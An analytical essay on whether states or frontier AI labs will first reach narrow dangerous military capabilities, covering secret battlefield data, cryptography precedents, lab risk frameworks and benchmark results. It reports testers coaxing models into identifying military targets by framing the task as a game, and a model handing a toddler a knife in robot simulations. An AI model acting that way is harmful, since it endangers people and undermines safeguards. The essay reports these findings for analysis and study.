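# Whether militaries and intelligence agencies will be first to narrow dangerous AI capabilities

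## What it means for a military to be ahead in one capability

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to search drone video, pick out targets, steer weapons, disrupt enemy radar, break into computer networks and sort intercepted communications. They seldom build the most capable general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, translating Persian and describing a photograph. Companies known as frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models, and states mostly buy them or pay to use them.

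A government has things that no AI lab has, including archives of intercepted messages, recordings from radars and submarines, footage of what its strikes hit, and ways into other countries' networks. These might let it reach one hazardous ability before any company does, even while it stays well behind in AI as a whole. Researchers and officials disagree about how likely that is, and the answer may well differ by field.

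A narrow capability is the ability to do one kind of task well. It can come from a specialised system, such as a program that only recognises radar pulses, or from a general-purpose model that is good at that task and thousands of others. A dangerous capability is one that could cause serious harm if someone misuses it, if it fails, or if the system acts against its operators' intent. One party has a capability lead over another when it is the first of the two to have an ability at a stated level of reliability.

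### Five parts of an operational capability

To use a narrow capability in a conflict, a state needs four things besides the model itself.

A military needs data that fit the task. For most military tasks the useful data are classified, and the usual way to use them is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The military must also already have access to the adversary's network, communications or equipment. Engineers have to connect the model to sensors, networks, weapons and the people who authorise their use. The military also needs legal authority both to collect the data and to act on the model's output.

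In civilian AI, too, gains in capability increasingly come from combining models with tools and operating environments, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come largely from Chinese companies and institutes. A ranking of models alone is therefore a less reliable guide to who can do what than it used to be.

One example is the automatic reading of intercepted radio traffic. Officers in a brigade talk to each other by radio, and the other side wants a translated summary within minutes, with the important messages at the top. The system has to separate the voice from the static, transcribe it, translate it, identify who is talking to whom, and flag any messages a human analyst should check.

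Companies have the best models for transcription and translation, and some have released models that anyone can download and run, so an agency can get a model without inventing anything. The data is harder to get. Military radio traffic is clipped and noisy, full of call signs and improvised code words, and little of it is public. But a signals intelligence agency, which collects communications and other electronic emissions, may have years of these recordings, along with transcripts made by its linguists. Fine-tuning requires such pairs of recordings and transcripts.

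Access here means having receivers within range, on aircraft, ships, satellites or hilltops. States own most of these, though in 2022 radio amateurs also recorded unencrypted radio traffic between Russian units in Ukraine. If the enemy encrypts its traffic, the listener also needs the keys or a flaw in the equipment, and a transcription model can't provide either. The agency and its contractors usually handle integration together, which involves running the software on secure computers, feeding it from the receivers and getting the output to an analyst who knows how to use it. Only the state has legal authority. Statutes and orders set out whom an agency may listen to, while a company that did the same thing on its own would in many countries be committing a crime.

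So an agency with a mediocre model could be reading the brigade's messages while a lab with a much better model can't read any. This doesn't settle who will develop the capability first, because a strong enough general model might need very little secret data to read the messages, and an agency that can't get the model onto its own computers gains nothing from its archive.

### Three meanings of "first"

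Saying that a country or company was first to an ability can mean that it was first to show the ability in a test, make it reliable in the field, or use it in operations. These steps can be years apart and need not come in that order.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a public tally. It uses public data from 2019 to 2024 to list 26 military systems with AI functions, and classes 3 as in development, 9 as demonstrated and 14 as deployed. Two of the demonstrated systems, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT, are versions of Meta's freely available Llama models fine-tuned for military work. The deployed systems include the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets and has been widely used in Ukraine. It reportedly has AI-based targeting, but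 outsiders can see that an army is using a weapon far more easily than they can see which of its functions are switched on.

Their list has no column for reliability, which is the hardest of the three to observe. Even if the software performs equally well in a test and in real use, the test can mislead because a larger share of its messages matter. Suppose the radio reader correctly flags 99 per cent of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that do not. On a test set with 500 of each kind, it raises 495 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its flags are right. In a day of real traffic, with 100,000 transmissions of which 100 matter, it flags 99 of the 100 and also 999 of the other 99,900, so about one flag in eleven is right. Analysts who trusted the test result would spend most of their day on messages that do not matter.

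Systems can also fail when conditions change, a problem that Simmons-Edler and colleagues call brittleness. Performance falls rapidly when a system meets conditions outside its training data, even if the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. They give the example of a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Testing can make this worse, because a system that engineers keep adjusting until it does well on one European range may get worse in places that its training data covered but where nobody has tested it. Some of these failures appear only in war, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments may look for conflicts in which to test their systems.

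In a hypothetical timeline for the radio reader, a lab's model beats every rival in January on a public set of noisy recordings. In March an army connects a weaker model to its receivers and starts acting on the output, mistakes included. An intelligence agency spends the year checking its own system against old intercepts and begins using it in December, with an error rate that its analysts know and have planned for. The lab was first on a test, but it has no receivers and may never read a live message. The army was the first to use a model in operations, but the last to have one it could rely on. The agency started using its system last, but was the first to have a reliable one. Each could truthfully claim to have been first, though the agency would not do so publicly.

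None of the three is enough by itself to judge danger. An unreliable system can kill people if an army is already using it, and even a reliable one can't kill anyone while it stays in a laboratory. Reliability in the field is the most informative of the three for judging a *lead*, but it usually has the least public evidence.

### The hazards that the labs' own rules cover

Frontier labs publish rules about which abilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires one. These rules are a natural starting point for comparing labs with states, but they cover only part of what the comparison requires.

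Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and for the automation of research in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has "tracked categories", for which OpenAI measures its models against set thresholds, and "research categories", which it studies but does not yet measure against such thresholds. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the framework's thresholds in September.

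| Hazard | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds for known and for novel weapons | Tracked |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked |
| AI acting against its operators | Threshold | Research categories |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category |
| Weapons development in general | An example under automated research; no evaluations for now | Absent |
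| Finding targets, guiding weapons | Absent | Absent |
| Jamming or deceiving radar | Absent | Absent |
| Exploiting intercepted communications | Absent | Absent |

Cyberattack is the one field where the capabilities an AI lab sets thresholds for are clearly ones a military wants. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, places the company's Astra model at "Critical", the framework's highest level. If someone gives it the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This hazardous ability appeared in a company's general-purpose model.

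A gap in the table does not always mean a lack of safeguards. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, and vetted security professionals can apply for looser limits. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether models would find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and they usually complied. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reported that about half complied immediately and almost all did after the testers said the task was for a game. These results suggest that labs have guarded target-finding much less closely than hacking, but they are weak evidence of skill, since a model can agree to find a target and then pick the wrong one.

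OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is relevant to state influence operations, but the framework again omits targeting and electronic warfare.

The criteria in OpenAI's framework may explain why the labs leave these capabilities out. To become a tracked category, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and automated targeting could cause that much harm in a large war. The "net new" criterion is probably what excludes these capabilities. A risk is net new if the same outcome was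 not possible, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021, and armies were finding targets and jamming radars long before then. The wording still leaves room to argue that a system which let a small army strike ten times as many targets would be new in scale and in cost. The risk is also hard to measure, because a realistic test of reading an enemy's radar would need recordings that states keep secret.

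The labs' weapons thresholds also mostly concern what a model adds for a novice, a terrorist group or a well-funded private team. Anthropic (2026) added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, but the corresponding row in version 3.4 is about a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. A military lead would come from a state that already has the money, the specialists and the secrets. Civilian reviews of AI risk tend not to address this gap. For example, the World Internet Conference report acknowledges the dangers of military AI but excludes military settings from its scope. In cyber operations, published evaluations can be compared with whatever becomes known about states. The two labs' frameworks give no such baseline for electronic warfare, so a claim that either side leads there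 has to rest on other evidence.

### Three kinds of harm and three views of who leads

Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to cause. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) described a case in which an Iran-linked operation used Anthropic's Claude to help target US naval forces. Escalation is a conflict growing wider or more violent, here because of what AI systems do or advise. For example, a machine patrolling a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot readily correct or stop it. People disagree about whether narrow military systems make loss of control more likely.

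Some hold that states will be first to develop narrow dangerous capabilities wherever the decisive data and access are secret. Others expect general-purpose models to improve so fast that they overtake specialised state programmes in most fields. Armed forces would then be customers for these models, much as the Pentagon is under its agreements with AI companies. A third group thinks that neither states nor AI companies will get far alone, and that the lead will go to the state that best combines a lab's model with its own data and access.

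## The case that states lead where data and access are secret

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, made part of this argument in its AI strategy, which lists data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate" among America's advantages. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) extended the comparison from other militaries to companies. He argued that commercial and classified AI have split permanently, and that classified AI will be more capable because it learns from intercepts, imagery and operational plans, "decades of collection that no commercial training set can replicate".

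Grogan names no classified system that beats a commercial one, and the military system he describes, which suggested targets during the American campaign in Iran, included Anthropic's Claude. But the argument still holds if there are a few fields where a state's data, feedback, legal powers and freedom to keep quiet matter more than a better model.

### What a state has and a lab does not

Ukraine has the clearest case for a data advantage. In March 2026 its Ministry of Defence described a collection of millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights (*Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*). Ukraine already uses the frames to train software that identifies targets on the ground and in the air. Foreign partners may train models on the collection but can't take the files away. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) explained in *Ukraine's AI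 Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that developers want the footage because it shows strikes and the ways targets try to escape them, while the leading language models learned mostly from the open internet. Synthetic footage is improving but is not yet a reliable substitute.

They also doubt that American and Israeli recordings would be an adequate substitute, since most come from overhead surveillance and from fighting weaker opponents. So the best data may belong to whoever is fighting the relevant kind of war, even if that is not the richest or most advanced state.

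Feedback may matter as much as data. AI companies have made models very good at writing software partly because a computer can run the code and check the result. In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency (NSA), made this point and contrasted software with warfare, where good data is scarce. An army at war gets its feedback from the battlefield. For software that steers a drone, they wrote, "the measure is whether the tank is hit". This feedback also goes out of date as the other side adapts. In 2024 Ukrainian drones began using image tracking to keep flying at a target after jamming cut the radio link, and in 2025 Russia regained an edge with drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed.

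The feedback can be ambiguous or wrong. A radar that goes quiet may have been jammed, or its crew may have switched it off. If an army records a strike on the wrong vehicle as a success, a model trained on those records will learn the mistake.

States can also practise where companies can't. The *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, the main American hacking law, does not prohibit lawfully authorised intelligence activity by US agencies. In Britain, according to King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber*, statutes passed in 1994 and 2016 let senior ministers authorise interference with equipment on national security grounds. The American communications regulator, the FCC, warned in *Cell Jammers, GPS Jammers, and Other Jamming Devices* (2012) that only authorised federal users may operate a radio jammer in the United States, even on private property. A company can attack its own network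 or simulate a jammer on a computer, while an agency can work inside an adversary's live network and learn what the defenders notice. The agency has permission only from its own government, and the target country's law will usually still forbid the intrusion.

Finally, a state does not have to publish what it finds or refuse requests it considers lawful. The Department of War ordered its buyers to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts and to avoid models whose usage policies limit lawful military work. A state has less of this freedom when it rents the model. According to Grogan, in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, then accepted much the same limits from OpenAI. Grogan proposes that agencies instead take open-weight models, which anyone can download and run,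 and fine-tune them on classified data on computers cut off from the internet. They would start with a weaker model, since Steckler and Winter-Levy put the best open models about a generation behind the frontier.

### Two discoveries that stayed secret

People who expect secret leads in AI can point to two examples from the history of codes. The first began at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to send a secret message first had to share a secret key with the recipient, and armed forces struggled to manage the huge number of keys they needed. James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, assumed like everyone else that there was no alternative.

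Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, then subtract it. The caller needed no key, because the recipient did the scrambling. Ellis realised in bed one night that the same idea might work for written messages. In January 1970 he circulated a proof that it was possible in principle, using lookup tables far too large to build.

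His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and sends the product openly. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the primes, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from a large enough product with an ordinary computer.

Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so the recipient sends their product, 15. To send the message 7, the sender raises 7 to the power 15, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 13. The recipient uses the primes to work out which powers will undo this, and here they are 3 and 1. Cubing 13 and dividing by 5 leaves 2, and dividing 13 by 3 leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3 is 7.

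Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Both start from the same two public numbers, a small number *x* and a large number *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *x*<sup>*a*</sup> on division by *q*. The other picks a secret number *b* and does the same with *x*<sup>*b*</sup>. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and again takes the remainder on division by *q*. Both get the remainder of *x*<sup>*ab*</sup>, which serves as the key. An eavesdropper sees everything they send but can't feasibly work out *a* or *b*.

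Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, published the general idea in June 1976 and this key exchange that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. These ideas make up public-key cryptography, which secures most online shopping and banking.

GCHQ did not disclose Ellis's invention of non-secret encryption until December 1997. Ellis wrote that most scientists gain by publishing, but cryptographers gain by limiting what adversaries know, and they give up a secret only when it has no further use. He kept the secret in conversation too. When Diffie suddenly asked him at a 1982 meeting how he had come to invent the technique, Ellis replied, "That is what you did," according to *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre.

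The second case is the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977. DES mixes a message with a secret key in 16 rounds, each time passing pieces of the result through fixed substitution tables. The government published the full design but not the reasons for it.

In July 1990, Biham and Shamir (1990) published *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, which described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attacker gets the machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine combines both messages in a pair with the same key, so the key doesn't affect the difference between them as they enter the tables. The tables turn some input differences into particular output differences more often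 than chance would. With enough pairs, the attacker can detect the resulting pattern in the output and work back to the key.

The full 16 rounds held up far better, by design. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that his team at IBM had known the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The attacker's best pattern survives two rounds in only about one pair in 234. It survives the twelve rounds that the attacker has to match in about one pair in 160 trillion, so the attack on full DES needs roughly 160 trillion chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasoning private, because the method worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's lead over other countries. The silence led many people to suspect a hidden weakness in DES.

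| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Public key exchange | Williamson, after January 1974; written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper, under 3 years as an idea |
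| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | About 16 years |

### How well the precedents fit

These cases show that a secret can last for years even when able outsiders are working on the same subject. They give less support to the claim about data, because Ellis worked from one old report and Cocks from number theory, and neither needed intercepts, access to an enemy network or results from the field. The state's advantage probably came from having a few talented people on problems that hardly anyone outside was studying, whereas thousands of talented people outside government now study AI.

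The work also needed very little equipment. Ellis said his proof took a few minutes, whereas training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power and a large staff. Google alone controls about a quarter of the world's computing power, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy. The Department of War does not plan to match that. It wants to draw on private investment and to have vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of public release. That target allows it to be up to a month behind the public on general-purpose models.

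Another reason DES is an awkward precedent is that IBM is a company. Coppersmith's account does not settle whether IBM or the NSA knew of the attack first, but it shows that a private firm knew a dangerous technique and kept it secret for the state's benefit. An AI lab could do the same, and it would then be hard to say whether the lab or the government was ahead.

GCHQ did little with its discovery of public-key cryptography. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers talk to people in their own chain of command, which can hand out keys, so they had less need than businesses of a way to communicate securely with strangers. Schneier goes too far in saying that GCHQ did not connect the idea with key management, since by Ellis's account that problem prompted the work. But the first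 military device to use public keys, a secure telephone, came only in the 1980s, well after academics had explained the method. According to Schneier, GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which became one of the technique's main uses.

Those who hold a lead can also misjudge how long it will last. According to Bomgardner, Ellis wrote in a classified paper in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme work, but a month later they had worked it out.

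Nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases, because the public knows only of leads that were disclosed or discovered by accident, as one was with the Flame malware in 2012. Others may still be secret. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University notes that Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, claimed the agency had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but offered no proof. According to Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith after his disclosure to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since, and Coppersmith did not answer.

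Agencies can keep their failures secret as well. An agency that spends ten years on a problem that an academic solves first has no reason to say so. Ellis volunteered that GCHQ had not anticipated one family of public-key schemes, though those turned out to be weak. Coppersmith conceded that, as far as he could remember, the DES team had not used the best defence against linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that outsiders found later. Without such admissions, the states' record would look better than it was, though it might look better still if all their secret successes were known.

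### The reply that narrow models are cheap

In response to the point about computing power, people who hold this view reasonably argue that a state can be first at one task without training a leading model. Grossman and Goldman point out that fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than the original training, and that small specialised models with good data often match or beat large ones in their own field. They want a "good enough" model inside a working system, and criticise the Department of War's strategy for chasing the "latest and greatest". They cite small models that found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's much larger Mythos model. That test came after Anthropic had announced Mythos's results, so it doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws first.

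Low cost helps everyone who has the data, including a rival army or a contractor that Ukraine lets train on its footage. The reply also assumes that the state can use the data it owns. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and a senior Navy technologist quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy said the fleet captures "minuscule percentages" of it. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, praised the military's data advantage but said "we are underutilizing this advantage" because too much of the data sits in separate programs where engineers can't see it. Battlefield data also loses value as tactics change, so an archive that takes five years to open may not be worth much by then.

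### What the view predicts in each field

If secret data and access decide who leads, states should be furthest ahead in electronic warfare. Recordings of enemy radars are secret, civilians can't legally practise jamming, and usually only a military learns whether a jammer worked. If a company built a better jamming system without military data, that would be strong evidence against this view.

Signals intelligence agencies should also lead in sorting and understanding intercepts. They are less certain to lead in code-breaking, despite the precedents, because it depends more on mathematical skill than on secret archives, and an AI lab may have more of that skill.

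Armies with recent, well-labelled combat footage are likely to lead in target-finding and weapon guidance. For now, that favours Ukraine and Russia over better-funded forces that are not fighting a similar war. The advantage is likely to be smaller in analysing drone video, because civilian footage also shows cars, roads and people. Secret recordings would help mainly with military equipment, camouflage and unusual sensors.

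In cyber operations, states should be better than labs at getting into particular networks and staying there, because they have the access and the permission. They have no such advantage in finding flaws in widely used software, which a lab can download and test as easily as a spy agency can. The high cyber rating of OpenAI's Astra therefore does not contradict the view that states lead where data and access are secret.

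States probably have the smallest lead in influence operations. The relevant text is public, and social media companies know more than any ministry about what people click on and share. A state might still have stolen private messages to draw on, and it can use a model that won't refuse such work.

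## The case that general-purpose models get there first

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In OpenAI's demonstrations, the model formatted legal documents, navigated websites and built 3D models of a house and a car transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts that the 3D models made people wonder whether Astra could also control robots. The following week an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five rounds the result was very good. OpenAI rates the same model "Critical" for hacking.

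People who expect labs to lead think that labs normally develop abilities an army wants without setting out to build them. In their view, broad training builds skills in coding, vision and reasoning, and these skills carry over to narrow tasks. Outsiders can't fully check whether such abilities were unintended, because labs keep most of their training data private and may have trained on these tasks more than they disclose.

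### How skills carry over

Finding a security flaw in a web server involves reading its code, tracing an unusual input, guessing where the program will mishandle it and writing a test to check. Programmers do the same things when they fix ordinary bugs, so a lab that trains a model to fix bugs is also teaching it much of a hacker's job. Similarly, finding a howitzer in a drone photograph requires recognising vehicles, judging their size and matching the picture to a map, all of which have civilian uses.

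The model still has to learn whatever is specific to the task, such as how that howitzer looks under camouflage netting. A user can teach it by including a few examples in the request, letting it practise and keep notes, or fine-tuning it. A model that programs well can also write a specialised program for the job, as a human engineer would.

Transfer should fail when nothing in the public data resembles the task, but a secret task can still resemble public knowledge. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes secrets about the physical world and algorithms from secrets about people, such as a cabinet's war plans. A clever enough person or AI system could in principle work out the first kind without stealing anything. One of the paper's examples is GCHQ's public-key cryptography, which outsiders rediscovered.

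Much of what matters in electronic warfare can't be worked out from physics alone. Physics limits what a radar can do, but its designers choose its wartime pulse patterns from a huge number of possibilities. Without recordings of those pulses, a model can't determine which patterns they chose.

### A specialised model in finance

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built a language model with about 50 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *BloombergGPT* (2023) tested whether training on high-quality financial data would improve results on financial tasks. The model often did better than older general models. On one test of whether news and social media posts were positive or negative about a company, it scored 75 out of 100, while the best of three older general models scored 53.

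That advantage didn't last. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading general model at the time) and with small models trained for a single task.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
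| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial figures | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |
| Picking out names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named parties are related | 46.9 | Not tested | 56.3 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks both were tested on, with its largest lead in numerical reasoning. But small models beat GPT-4 on three of the five tasks. All the tests used public datasets, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in training.

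The small model that picked out names used a much older and simpler technique. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial documents, 26 points above GPT-4. When it was trained on general text instead, it scored only 17.2, almost 40 points below GPT-4. A specialised military model's performance could drop in the same way when an enemy changes its equipment.

GPT-4 also scored higher than its predecessor, ChatGPT, on the tasks where it lost to a specialised model. In identifying relationships, for example, it scored 47 to ChatGPT's 30. If each new general model gains that much, a specialised model needs a steady supply of new data to stay ahead.

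### Protein design and robots in late 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI was designing proteins with GPT-4b micro, a model it had trained for that purpose. By November 2026, its general models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, according to the company's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*.

In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to one of five target proteins, as many drugs do. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which designs to test. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35, or 10.9 per cent, stuck to their targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, but nobody ran the two side by side,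 so the comparison is rough. Results also varied by target, with 18 of the 35 successes on one target and only one on another.

General-purpose models beat specialised ones in some computer-based tests. At building a protein around a fixed fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for the specialised RFdiffusion, but GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. At predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93 per cent and the specialised DiffDock-L 50 per cent, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The general-purpose models were weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

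So general models had caught up on several tasks within about 15 months, though they still relied on specialised models for the laboratory work. OpenAI also still offers a purpose-built biology model, which it launched in April with *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Biology is a favourable case for transfer because scientists have published protein structures for decades, whereas no comparable public collection exists for Russian or Chinese military radars.

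Robot control is a harder test, since the internet has far more text than recordings of robots at work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

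GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But no model got all the laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. These models are better at working out what to do than at handling wet plates or loose cloth, which is hard to learn from written descriptions.

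That test included no specialised robot models, and results were mixed in the contests that did. In October, *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, described a simulation in which general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. All four general models lost to a specialised one at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cited two other studies in which Astra beat the best specialised models at handling objects. By late November, general language models held the top two places in a robot index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), though most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

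General-purpose models can also be too slow for some military tasks. Toropov (2026) reported in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at selecting objects with a real two-armed robot, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. But each attempt cost about $5, and the testers had to adjust the set-up to allow for Astra's delays. A model in a distant data centre can't respond fast enough to guide a drone in its last second of flight, and a jammer may have far less time than that.

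A model's good behaviour may carry over less well than its skills. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models nearly always acted safely in written scenarios but often failed when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the results suggest that a lab's written tests can make a model look more dependable than it would be in a weapon or vehicle.

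### OpenAI's argument about strategic advantage

Pruet and colleagues argued that broadly useful technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea, came from commercial navigation and let navies reach countries that had once been safe from them. They wrote that in AI, "the more general models may have the greatest potential" to transform security, because such models can speed up science, planning and the understanding of events. They also think general systems are replacing specialised functions.

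One argument for general-purpose models getting there first is that the leading ones have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. If this continues, the group that reaches one important threshold first will also be first to many others. A state would then have trouble staying ahead in one field while a lab pulled ahead in the rest.

Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's entire research, development and testing budget for 2025 was about $140 billion, and AI was only part of it. The comparison is rough, since much of the private money pays for computers that serve customers.

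The paper is weaker evidence about narrow abilities. It leaves out image recognition and the late stages of targeting, two of the fields where a state might lead. Pruet and colleagues also allow for "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few areas. Abilities don't always rise together, as with robots that can play the piano but can't do the laundry. They summarize deep learning as able to solve any problem with a measurable goal, given enough computing power and data. States have most of the data for jamming and signals intelligence.

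OpenAI also sells general models to the US military, so it benefits if officials believe such models matter most. This conflict of interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the paper doesn't compare any commercial model with a classified system.

### What the Pentagon bought in May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies will provide their technology for "lawful operational use", including combat and intelligence work. The announcement doesn't include prices or model names.

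The agreements are good evidence that the department has no general models of its own that make commercial ones unnecessary. If it had, it would hardly take on the trouble and security risks of outside software. The agreements are also evidence that it wants commercial models for more than office work.

The deals are poor evidence about which company leads. The department describes all eight companies as leading frontier AI companies, but Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and Amazon and Oracle supply much of the computing on which other companies' models run. Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models, is not among the eight. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributed this to the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on military use. The department also said that 1.3 million of its staff had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months, which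 shows wide use but not whether the models can do anything that a secret system can't.

An agency could buy general tools and still have a secret lead in specialised ones. It could use ChatGPT to summarise reports while running a code-breaking system that no company knows about. The May agreements don't rule this out, and an agency with such a system would still have good reason to buy ordinary office tools.

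Those who expect labs to lead can reply that a secret system has to stay ahead of general models that keep improving, which BloombergGPT failed to do. But an agency can also use a new general model to improve its own system, and can combine it with data that the lab lacks. The reply is therefore strong for tasks that depend on reasoning or public knowledge, but weak for tasks that depend on secret recordings. If an agency replaced a specialised system with a general model because it did the same job better, that would be much better evidence that labs will lead.

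### Predictions for each field

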